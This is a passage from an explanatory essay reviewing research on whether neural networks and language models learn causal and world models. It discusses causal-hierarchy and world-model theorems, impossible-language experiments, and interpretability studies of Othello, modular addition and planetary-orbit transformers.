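Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical. For every structural causal model, there is another that matches it on the probability of every possible observation but differs on the effect of some intervention. For almost every model, there is another that also matches it on the effect of every intervention but differs on some counterfactual. "Almost every" means that if you drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

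Another of their examples shows the gap between interventions and counterfactuals. In a randomised trial, half the treated patients survive, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or half the patients may survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it in the first case, but would have survived without it in the second. A trial of this sort cannot distinguish these two cases, however large it is.

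The theorem establishes a limit in principle on what data can show, and the limit applies to people as much as to machines. A person given only the table for the two lamps could not work out the wiring either. People get past the limit by experimenting or by making assumptions. For example, if you know that no wire runs from Y to X and that there is no hidden timer, you can conclude from the table that X causes Y. Bareinboim and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rule out causal inference in general, and they point to methods that recover parts of a causal structure from observations plus fairly mild assumptions. A learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well, can serve as such an assumption, though it may be the wrong one.

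### Text that reports experiments

A language model's training data consists of text people wrote, including reports of experiments. Anyone who reads "We connected lamp X to a battery, and Y was lit in 80 of the next 100 checks" learns the result of an intervention. Under the theorem, a learner needs information from the level of the question or above, but it doesn't need to have run the experiment itself. Textbooks and accident reports also contain counterfactuals.

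Programs can also intervene. Bareinboim and colleagues place ordinary learning from fixed data at the level of association and reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. The things a program can learn by intervening depend on what it acts on. A model rewarded for correct algebra learns what happens when it writes a different next step, but not how lamps or drugs work. A model that can run code or operate laboratory equipment can test hypotheses about the things those tools affect.

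Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that training a language model on text about causes doesn't make it able to reason causally. They define a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables encode causal facts about other causal models. For example, the fact that smoking causes cancer describes a mechanism in a model of the body, but in a model of what people write, it helps explain why the words "smoking", "causes" and "cancer" appear together. A program that learned only the correlation between those words could correctly answer "Does smoking cause cancer?" without a model of the body. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this is what happens whenever a language model gets a causal question right, and that the models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". They add that the models they tested did not recite it very well.

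Zečević and colleagues' explanation is plausible for familiar facts, and it is a good reason to distrust tests that rely on them. It is still a conjecture, although they also assert that language models cannot be causal. The explanation is less plausible for a machine invented for the test, because the training text cannot contain facts about that machine. They could reply that the text contains many inferences of the same form about other machines. But applying a general form of inference correctly to unfamiliar variables is a large part of what people mean by causal reasoning.

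*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) describes another way to benefit from text. A learner that never acts during training can still pick up a strategy for experimenting and use it once it is allowed to act. For example, a program might be trained on recordings of someone who meets a series of unfamiliar panels, tries each switch in turn, and then uses whichever one worked. The recordings don't show which switch works on the next panel, but if the program has learned to imitate the procedure, it can find out by trying them. This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the program collects its own experimental data during the test.

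Lampinen and colleagues report that such learning is possible in several settings, particularly when the training data includes explanations. They note that their demonstration depends on simplifying assumptions and that learning by acting can be much more effective. They expect models fine-tuned in an active setting to acquire more robust strategies than models trained only passively.

### Agents that cope with change

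The hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can know from its data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024), of Google DeepMind, instead used what an agent can do to work out what it must know. They proved that an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps choosing well after a sufficiently wide range of changes to that environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. To judge the patients' risks without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

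The two lamps show how the proof works. An agent bets on whether Y is lit and wins a pound if it is right. Before each bet, you tell it that you will force X on with probability q and otherwise force Y off. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is lit is 0.8q, so a perfect agent switches to betting on "lit" when q passes 0.625. If Y causes X, the probability is 0.5q, and betting on "lit" is never the better choice. From a switch at 0.625, you can calculate the effect of X on Y as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, without looking inside the agent or asking it about causes.

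An imperfect agent gives you the same information less precisely. If it waited until q reached 0.65 before switching, it would lose at most 4 pence a bet on average, and you would estimate the effect at 0.77. Richens and Everitt showed that when the agent's losses are small, the errors in such estimates grow in proportion to them. Some weak causal links may be impossible to recover from an imperfect agent.

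Their conditions are demanding:

- The agent does well after every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions.
- Somebody tells it what has changed, or it manages without being told.
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. A forecaster meets this condition, but a robot usually doesn't. (Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to robots.)
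- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.

Even then, the theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments. It also covers only the effects of interventions. The recovered model gives the effect of any treatment on a population, but it may not determine whether a particular patient would have lived without that treatment.

### What "must have learned" means

In these proofs, an agent has learned a causal model if someone could calculate the model from the agent's policy, the rule that sets its action in each situation. Richens and Everitt call the two "informationally equivalent". A table that listed the right bet for every possible change to the panel would satisfy the theorem, although nobody would say it understood lamps. In practice, no table could be large enough for a complicated environment, so a real agent that met the conditions would have to store the information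 more compactly. But the theorem doesn't establish that the agent consults a model when it decides, or that it could state one.

The definition still rules out some things that an earlier theorem counts as models. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published their "good regulator theorem" under a title claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but they proved something much weaker. You could not calculate the wiring of a panel from a controller that does the same thing in every state, yet Richens and Everitt point out that such a controller can count as a "model" in Conant and Ashby's sense.

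Richens and Everitt also warn that an agent can't always learn the causal model it needs. If its training data and assumptions don't determine the causal structure, it can't learn that structure and so can't become robust. We should therefore expect a program trained only on the table for the two lamps to fail some of the bets. This supports a restricted form of the critics' case, that a system that has learned only correlations will make mistakes when conditions change, however accurate it was before. But the same result undercuts any claim that a machine could pass every such test and still have no causal information.

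### Agents that pursue many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues answered him in *General agents contain world models* (2025) with a second theorem, in which the environment stays the same and the goals vary. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

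A robot faces a door with an unreliable button, and you offer it a choice of two goals, both involving 100 presses. If it turns left first, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times; if it turns right first, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot's first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If the button works 80 per cent of the time, a perfect robot turns right for every k up to 79 and left from 80 onwards. The value of k at which it changes direction gives you the button's reliability, and you can repeat the procedure for every action in every state.

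The longer the sequences of subgoals the agent can handle, the more accurate the recovered model. Let n be the greatest number of subgoals and δ the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. Then the error in an estimated probability p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. For a rare event with p = 0.001, the same agent's error could be almost five times the probability itself, so it may know very little about rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent cares only about the immediate next step, you can't infer the probabilities even from perfect success, so its success doesn't prove that it has a world model, though it might have one.

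A world model in this sense also contains less information than a causal model. If X and Y change at the same moment, the agent can achieve all its goals without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X. This is the same question as the one about the lamps. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

### Whether any existing system qualifies

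Both theorems have the form "if an agent is this capable, it must have a model". Someone who thinks that language models lack causal models can accept both and deny that any language model is that capable. Tests would struggle to show that one is, because the 2024 theorem requires success across infinitely many mixtures of interventions, while a benchmark has a finite number of questions and usually doesn't intervene on anything.

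The 2025 theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Language models don't fit, since they normally sample their tokens at random and see only part of any real situation. Cifuentes (2026) removed the assumptions of full visibility and consistent choice in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Acting randomly therefore doesn't remove an agent's need for a world model, although a random agent yields a less accurate one. The proof requires δ to be below one half.

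Richens and colleagues also state their theorem for an agent that meets the same standard on every goal up to a given length, although their proof requires this only for a small subset of those goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that whatever relative success rate you choose, an imperfect agent without memory will fall below it on some sufficiently long goal. Many of these goals require keeping count, so the proof doesn't show that an agent with memory would fail too. But the result fits what people see in practice, where an agent may be reliable at some steps of a web task and very unreliable at others.

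Lu and colleagues suggest checking a model one transition at a time. If an agent does well on a set of goals that depend on a single transition, such as what happens when it submits a checkout form, then it must have roughly the right probability for that transition, even if it is wrong about others. For the values used above (p = 0.8, n = 101, δ = 0.1), their bound is about 0.03, half the earlier one. Their algorithm compares the agent's behaviour with the true probability, which the examiner has to supply. It can therefore confirm that an agent has learned something the examiner already knows, but it can't verify something the agent has newly discovered.

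The experimental evidence is encouraging but comes from small systems. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, yet the recovered probabilities were accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes a related method for agents that learn Q-values, estimates of how well each action will turn out. These agents are not trained to predict what their environment will do next, but under certain conditions the method can recover the environment's dynamics from their Q-values. The recovered model can then be used for goals the agent never trained on.

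The variety of goals matters a great deal here. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), agents that perfectly maximise a single reward have policies that contain only part of the information about their environment. Next-token prediction is also a single objective, but it covers text about a huge variety of situations. None of these theorems determines how much a network must represent about those situations to predict the text well.

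## Experiments with languages that humans could not learn

Chomsky and his co-authors claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". They saw this as part of a wider defect, because they think people are also limited in which explanations they can rationally conjecture, while machine learning systems are not. Researchers can test the claim about languages by training their own networks.

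### What makes a language impossible

English turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "will", to the front. "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?" If the statement has two auxiliaries, as in "The dog that can swim will bark", the one in the main clause moves, which gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A rule that moved the first auxiliary would be easier to state, but it would produce the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

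Linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that the grammatical rules of human languages refer to clauses and phrases, never to a word's position in the sentence. They call a language impossible if its rules depend on counting words. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) gives an example for negation. If a sentence has an odd number of words, you add "not" at the end, as in "The girl is given cats not". If the number is even, you add it at the beginning, as in "Not the horse has enjoyed the school".

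An adult could follow this rule as a game. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues in which subjects learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. But Broca's area, a brain area important for speech, gradually disengaged while they used the impossible rules. So "impossible" has to mean something like "not learnable in the way children learn a first language". Nobody can check that directly, because it would mean raising children on such a language. The evidence is mostly that no known language works this way.

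### Small models trained on altered English

The essay's claim about equal facility linked to a 2020 paper by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, which found that recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, easily learned grammatical agreement even in partly reversed sentences. Chatbots use a newer design, the transformer, which can draw on all the earlier words in its context at once.

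In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on BabyLM, a collection of texts meant to resemble what a child hears. The model was GPT-2 small, a 2019 design with about 124 million parameters. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the researchers made a dozen impossible languages by altering the text. In some they shuffled or reversed the words. In another they moved the verb's ending four words to the right, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf s".

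The researchers measured learning by perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average penalty per token. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. GPT-2 had more difficulty with every altered language than with English. Models trained on the ordinary rule for verb endings also gave lower probabilities to violations of their rule than models trained on the counting rule gave to violations of theirs.

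Perplexity is a fairer measure for some of these languages than for others. Ten different words can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so if the shuffle is random, even a perfect predictor will do worse than on English. But each reversed sentence corresponds to exactly one English sentence. A perfect predictor would give both the same probability, so any difference comes from the learner. Futrell and Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, think transformers have an inductive bias towards information locality, the tendency in human languages for words that help predict each other to be close together.

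Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, identified a confound in the most important comparison. The ordinary rule put the ending right beside its verb, while the counting rule put it further away, so GPT-2 may have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting. A better comparison would use a structural rule that also creates distance, such as "put the ending after the object". Both rules give the same result in the bookshelf sentence. But "He cleans his bookshelf on sunny mornings" would become "He clean his bookshelf s on sunny mornings" under the structural rule and "He clean his bookshelf on sunny s mornings" under the counting rule. The original experiment does not show which of these rules GPT-2 would find easier.

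### Other languages, other results

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences to match the content. They altered each language by reversing or shuffling its words according to fixed rules. In every language except Italian, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all the altered versions at every stage of training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens very slightly lowered perplexity, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the real language's advantage over some altered versions faded as training went on.

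The results were less clear when they pooled the languages. Ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. A classifier that used only perplexities to sort real from impossible languages got an F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one measure, on which 1 is perfect.

Yang and colleagues also tested two word orders that no known language uses, one of which produces phrases like "books three the fantastically interesting". Text in these orders had lower perplexity than natural text in all four languages they tested, although the difference was clear only in English. The altered text was probably easier to predict because it always followed its order, whereas real languages allow exceptions. On a separate test of whether a model favored its own language's word order in new sentences, models trained on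 natural text did better than models trained on the two altered orders.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a much more negative result with the same kind of model. They took Wikipedia text in nine languages and altered each in six ways. In the resulting 54 comparisons, the real language was easier to learn 28 times, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). GPT-2 learned the real language more easily than a version with neighbouring words swapped in eight of nine cases, but more easily than a fully reversed version in only two.

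Part of the disagreement may come from how Ziv and colleagues counted their comparisons. They gave a pair of nearly identical learning curves as much weight as a pair with a wide gap, and many of their pairs were nearly identical. One of their alterations only swaps the first and third words of each sentence, so a large difference would be surprising. They also split text into words differently from the earlier studies and left out a gradual start to training, and they concede that such choices could change the results. But they argue, reasonably, that if learning curves revealed a human-like bias, the result should not depend so heavily on these choices.

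Wang and Ma's results also depended on the training data. After they trained GPT-2 small on 10,000 simple generated sentences, the average penalty was 0.83 for ordinary English, 1.63 for English with the odd-and-even negation rule and 1.81 for reversed English. On BabyLM, reversed English was still harder than ordinary English (3.54 against 2.81), but the negation rule made almost no difference (2.73). For LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, the penalty differed little between the languages on either dataset. Wang and Ma trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance in the starting values.

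### Larger models

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tried models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the increase in perplexity over unaltered English for some of their languages.

| Change to English | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
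| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Verb marker moved four words | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Reversal from a random point onwards | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the original meaning can be recovered. This conclusion is closer to Chomsky's position than to Kallini's. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model did slightly better on fully reversed English than on the control.

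But Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the large models instead of training them from scratch. Qwen2.5 had already processed about 18 trillion tokens, so it knew English and had only to learn the alteration. The sharp fall between the first two columns may therefore be due more to that earlier training than to size. Within the Qwen family, making the model 28 times larger reduced the gap for fixed shuffles only from 21.8 to 17.0 per cent. These results show that a large trained model can adapt to a strange grammar, but not that it would have learned one as easily as English from the start.

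### Ungrammatical sentences and merely odd ones

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on ordinary text responds distinctively to ungrammatical sentences. They changed the endings of 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water." The ending "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is grammatical but a strange thing to want, and "cold laptops" is grammatical but nonsensical.

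All eight models tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, gave all three kinds of sentence lower probabilities than the original. Every model gave the lowest probabilities to the sentences with laptops, not to the ungrammatical ones. Seven gave the ungrammatical "water cold" and "cold tears" about the same probability on average, and the eighth gave "cold tears" a lower one.

A sentence with a low probability therefore isn't necessarily ungrammatical. Chomsky made a similar point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is improbable but grammatical. Leivada and colleagues' result is a problem for arguments on either side that infer grammatical knowledge directly from probabilities. It doesn't show that models lack this knowledge, since a model could represent grammar internally and combine it with everything else that affects a word's probability.

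### Bowers and Mitchell against Kallini and Potts

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the experiments support Chomsky. They point out that GPT-2 learned several of Kallini's languages almost as easily as English. The hardest was a random shuffle, which had no word order to learn. The next hardest used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so the model had to learn many arbitrary languages at once. It also had to predict words without information about which shuffle applied, because it processes text from left to right and the sentence's length isn't available in advance. These languages would be hard for any learner, so GPT-2's difficulty with them is no evidence of a human-like bias.

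They also argue from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. On this argument, it is unsurprising that GPT-2 learns some things badly, but even one impossible language that it learns easily is evidence against it as a model of human learning. They stress that language models need many orders of magnitude more text than a child does.

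Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered language was harder than English, not just two. Both descriptions can be accurate. In Jia and colleagues' run of GPT-2, fully reversed English was harder than the control, but only by 1.1 per cent. That is an advantage for the control, but hardly the kind of barrier Chomsky has in mind.

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, defend using the experiments differently, to find where GPT-2's preferences match human ones, work out what causes the match, and then change the model's design to see whether the match improves. For example, transformers, unlike people, have near-perfect memory for thousands of words, and reducing that memory might strengthen the preference for keeping related words close together. This approach doesn't require GPT-2 to be a faithful model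 of a child. Kallini and Potts also doubt that learning a language is all-or-nothing, for models or for people.

This is a sensible research programme, but it doesn't rebut Bowers and Mitchell, who ask whether existing models learn as people do. On that narrower question, their argument is stronger. But "equal facility" implies that the models have no preferences at all, and Bowers and Mitchell haven't shown that. According to *Language Re-generation* (2026), the evidence shows only a partial overlap between the biases of language models and human limits, which fits the mixed results better than either extreme.

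### Being able to learn something and preferring it

A learner that can learn almost anything may still be strongly biased towards some things. The best-known demonstration is a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues with networks that classify photographs. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". The networks learned the random labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them, and then did no better than chance on new pictures. With the correct labels, the same networks classified most new pictures correctly, so their ability to memorise random labels had not stopped them from finding real regularities.

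Futrell and Mahowald argue that, for language, the hard limits on what a large network can represent matter less than its soft preferences among the things it can represent. So the essay may be right that the programs can learn almost anything, but wrong to conclude that they treat everything alike.

The clearest way to find which rule a learner prefers is to train it on data that fit two rules, then test it where the rules disagree. Questions like "Can the dog swim?" fit both a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the first auxiliary. Futrell and Mahowald cite work by Tom McCoy and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained on such data followed the first-auxiliary rule. They also cite later work by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, in which networks trained on the same data with a more realistic objective followed the main-clause rule. The bias therefore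 depended on how the network was trained as well as on what it could learn.

Chomsky and colleagues confuse capacity with preference in the same way in their flat-Earth example. Leivada and colleagues accept that a model can learn an impossible concept from its training data, but call this trivial because people can too.

Training on a mixture of true and false claims makes a better test. Suppose the training data contain both flat-Earth claims and airline timetables. On the disc that flat-Earthers usually draw, with the North Pole at the centre, Sydney and Santiago are more than twice as far apart as on a globe. Yet nonstop flights between them take about 13 hours. A network with the capacity for either solution could keep the disc and memorise this flight and many others as exceptions, or it could represent a globe and get all of them roughly right. If training favours the simpler solution,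 the network can use the globe to predict flight times and still learn that some people write that the Earth is flat. The essay gives no evidence about which solution training favours.

### Stubborn John

The essay's other linguistic test is how a program interprets "John is too stubborn to talk to", which is about other people talking to John. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would be the one talking. The essay draws an analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. A program that followed this analogy would take the test sentence to mean that John won't talk to somebody or other.

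This test is weaker than it looks, even apart from the sentence's fame, because sentences with the same structure, such as "The soup is too hot to eat", are common. A program that worked purely by analogy could interpret the sentence about John correctly by using the soup sentence as its model instead of "John ate". A harder test would include a sentence that the analogy wrongly allows, such as "John is too stubborn to visit anyone who talked to". By analogy, this should mean that John is so stubborn that other people won't visit anyone who talked to him, but English speakers reject the sentence. Linguists call the clause beginning with "who" an island, because a missing word inside it can't refer to something outside it in this way. Ziv and colleagues cite work by Nur Lan and others in which language models did not match people on sentences containing islands.

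In *Large Linguistic Models*, Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes also asked several models to analyse language explicitly, as a linguist would, by drawing the tree structures of sentences and working out rules of pronunciation from data. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than the others. Some of the data came from small languages that the researchers had made up, so the model could not have found the rules in a textbook. Working out such a rule is a modest example of proposing a general account of unfamiliar facts.

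Elliot Murphy and colleagues were less impressed by the models they tested. One of their prompts defined "glart" as both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, say they weren't sure how to answer. When they gave the prompt to Claude Opus 4.6, it produced the intended answer, along with a note that the analysis would change if "glart" reversed the subject and object of "please", as "like" does. They admit that one prompt is poor evidence. They also note that a model may use different mechanisms to answer questions about grammar and to write grammatical text, much as most fluent speakers can't draw a syntax tree.

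### Whether explanation needs human limits

Every learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some hypotheses over others, because infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of observations. Without one, a learner would have no basis for predicting anything new, let alone explaining it. To that extent, Chomsky and colleagues are right that explanation depends on constraints. Their step from constraints in general to the ones that shape human grammar is harder to justify.

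*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes impossible languages as a way to compare people and models by what they fail to learn. Shared failures are good evidence that two learners work alike. But being able to learn an impossible language, such as backwards English, does not make a learner's explanation of the tides any worse.

Science also needs rules that depend on counting, as Wang and Ma's negation rule does, even though human grammar seems to exclude them. For example, atomic nuclei with even numbers of protons and neutrons tend to be more stable than nuclei with odd numbers. Physicists discovered this and then explained it by the way protons and neutrons form pairs. A mind that could learn only the patterns found in natural grammars would have missed this pattern.

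Chomsky can answer this with his long-standing suggestion that people's capacity for forming scientific theories is separate from their capacity for language and has its own limits. If so, experiments with shuffled and reversed sentences test the wrong capacity. A network could match every human preference about grammar and still favor a long list of planetary positions over Newton's law.

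## Small models trained to predict a known system

Researchers can test whether a network only matches patterns or builds explanations by training it on data from a system whose rules they already know. The data contains only the system's output, such as the moves of a game or the positions of a planet, and the network is trained only to predict what comes next. The researchers then look for the rules inside the network or in how it handles a new task. A network trained only on planetary positions can't have copied the law of gravitation from a textbook. Large language models are harder to test this way because their training text often states the rules outright.

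### Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times.

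In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. Nothing in the data stated that there was a board, that B4 is next to C4, or that discs have colours. On new games, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. They also trained a model without the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. On those excluded games, which it could not have memorised, its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

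The model might still have relied on statistical regularities in the sequences of moves, so Li and colleagues used probes to look for the board inside it. A probe is a small, separate classifier that learns to predict something from a network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Here it predicted whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so the probe alone can't explain the low error rate.

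A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations partway through a calculation, changing the probe's output for one disc to the opposite colour, and let the network finish. They then compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce (2.59 errors against 0.06). The training data had no examples of which moves would be legal on such boards, so the network must have been calculating them from something that works like a board.

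Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe because a linear one, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. This is convenient because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players. A linear probe for this distinction classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, and adding a single vector to each layer's activations was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

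Other studies have found similar representations in different networks. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

But the board representation doesn't account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares became readable. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are usually legal moves, so shortcuts may work well. Flipping a disc in the board representation still changed the predicted moves then, which suggests that the network uses both the board and the shortcuts.

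*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examined how the network works out the state of the board. It tentatively concludes that the network combines many rules, each covering a small area, rather than using a short algorithm. One rule is that if a player takes A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves.

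Commenters on the report replied that an eight-layer transformer couldn't replay up to 60 moves in order, as a person would. It has to do much of the work in parallel, and even an exact algorithm can look like many unrelated local checks when run that way. That is a good reason not to treat local rules as proof that the network lacks a model of the game. But a short program can follow the rules of Othello perfectly, while this network, with 25 million parameters, still makes occasional mistakes.

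### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums on such a clock and kept the rest for testing. The network quickly got every training sum right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised its examples. With further training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

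Nanda and colleagues worked out from the network's parameters how it was adding. It represents each number as a rotation, so 100 could be 100/113 of a full turn and 20 could be 20/113. It combines the rotations with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The result is 120/113 of a turn, which points in the same direction as 7/113. For every possible answer c to the sum a + b, it then calculates

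cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

The score is 1, its maximum, when c is correct. If k were 1, the wrong answer 8 would score almost as high, at 0.998. The network instead uses five faster rotations (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbour 8 would score about −2.

When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better. They also found that the general method developed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters, cleared those answers away. Grokking did not occur without such a pressure, so fitting the examples wasn't enough to produce the general method.

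Networks with other designs learn related solutions. Some average the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that received the numbers as pictures. This network also generalised late and used rotations.

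These experiments show that a network trained to fit examples can do more than store them and match new cases against them. But a general method is not yet an explanation. A person who understood why 100 + 20 is 7 on a clock with 113 hours could immediately add on a clock with 100 hours. The network can't, because all its rotations are multiples of 1/113 of a turn.

### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler showed in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also covers falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would get from orbits to the law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.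 On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a set of predictions accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. They applied symbolic regression to its answers, which means that a program searched for a short formula that fitted them. Newton's law is

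F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all.

The researchers ran the same procedure on a simple learner they call an oracle, which is given the true masses, positions and velocities. The oracle has no built-in physics and only looks up the two most similar cases in its data, but the formula search recovered Newton's law from its outputs all five times. Since even a lookup method succeeds when given the right variables, the transformer probably failed because it hadn't derived them from the positions.

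A planet's mass is hard to infer from its orbit. The planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on its own mass, just as heavy and light apples fall alike, but the force on the planet does depend on it. The orbit alone therefore can't reveal the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance changed within a system. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does depend on both masses. The formula was still wrong, because it had the force falling exponentially as the distance grew.

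### The inductive bias probe

A single failure with forces could be peculiar to that task, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It tests what a network treats as similar when it learns something new from a few examples, whereas the probes in the Othello experiments examined activations.

Their simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions, starting at position 1. The network trains on sequences of the moves "left", "right" and "stay". The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" look different but both end at position 2. The probe has four steps:

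1. Choose a possible world model, which assigns a state to every input. In this case, the state is the walker's position.
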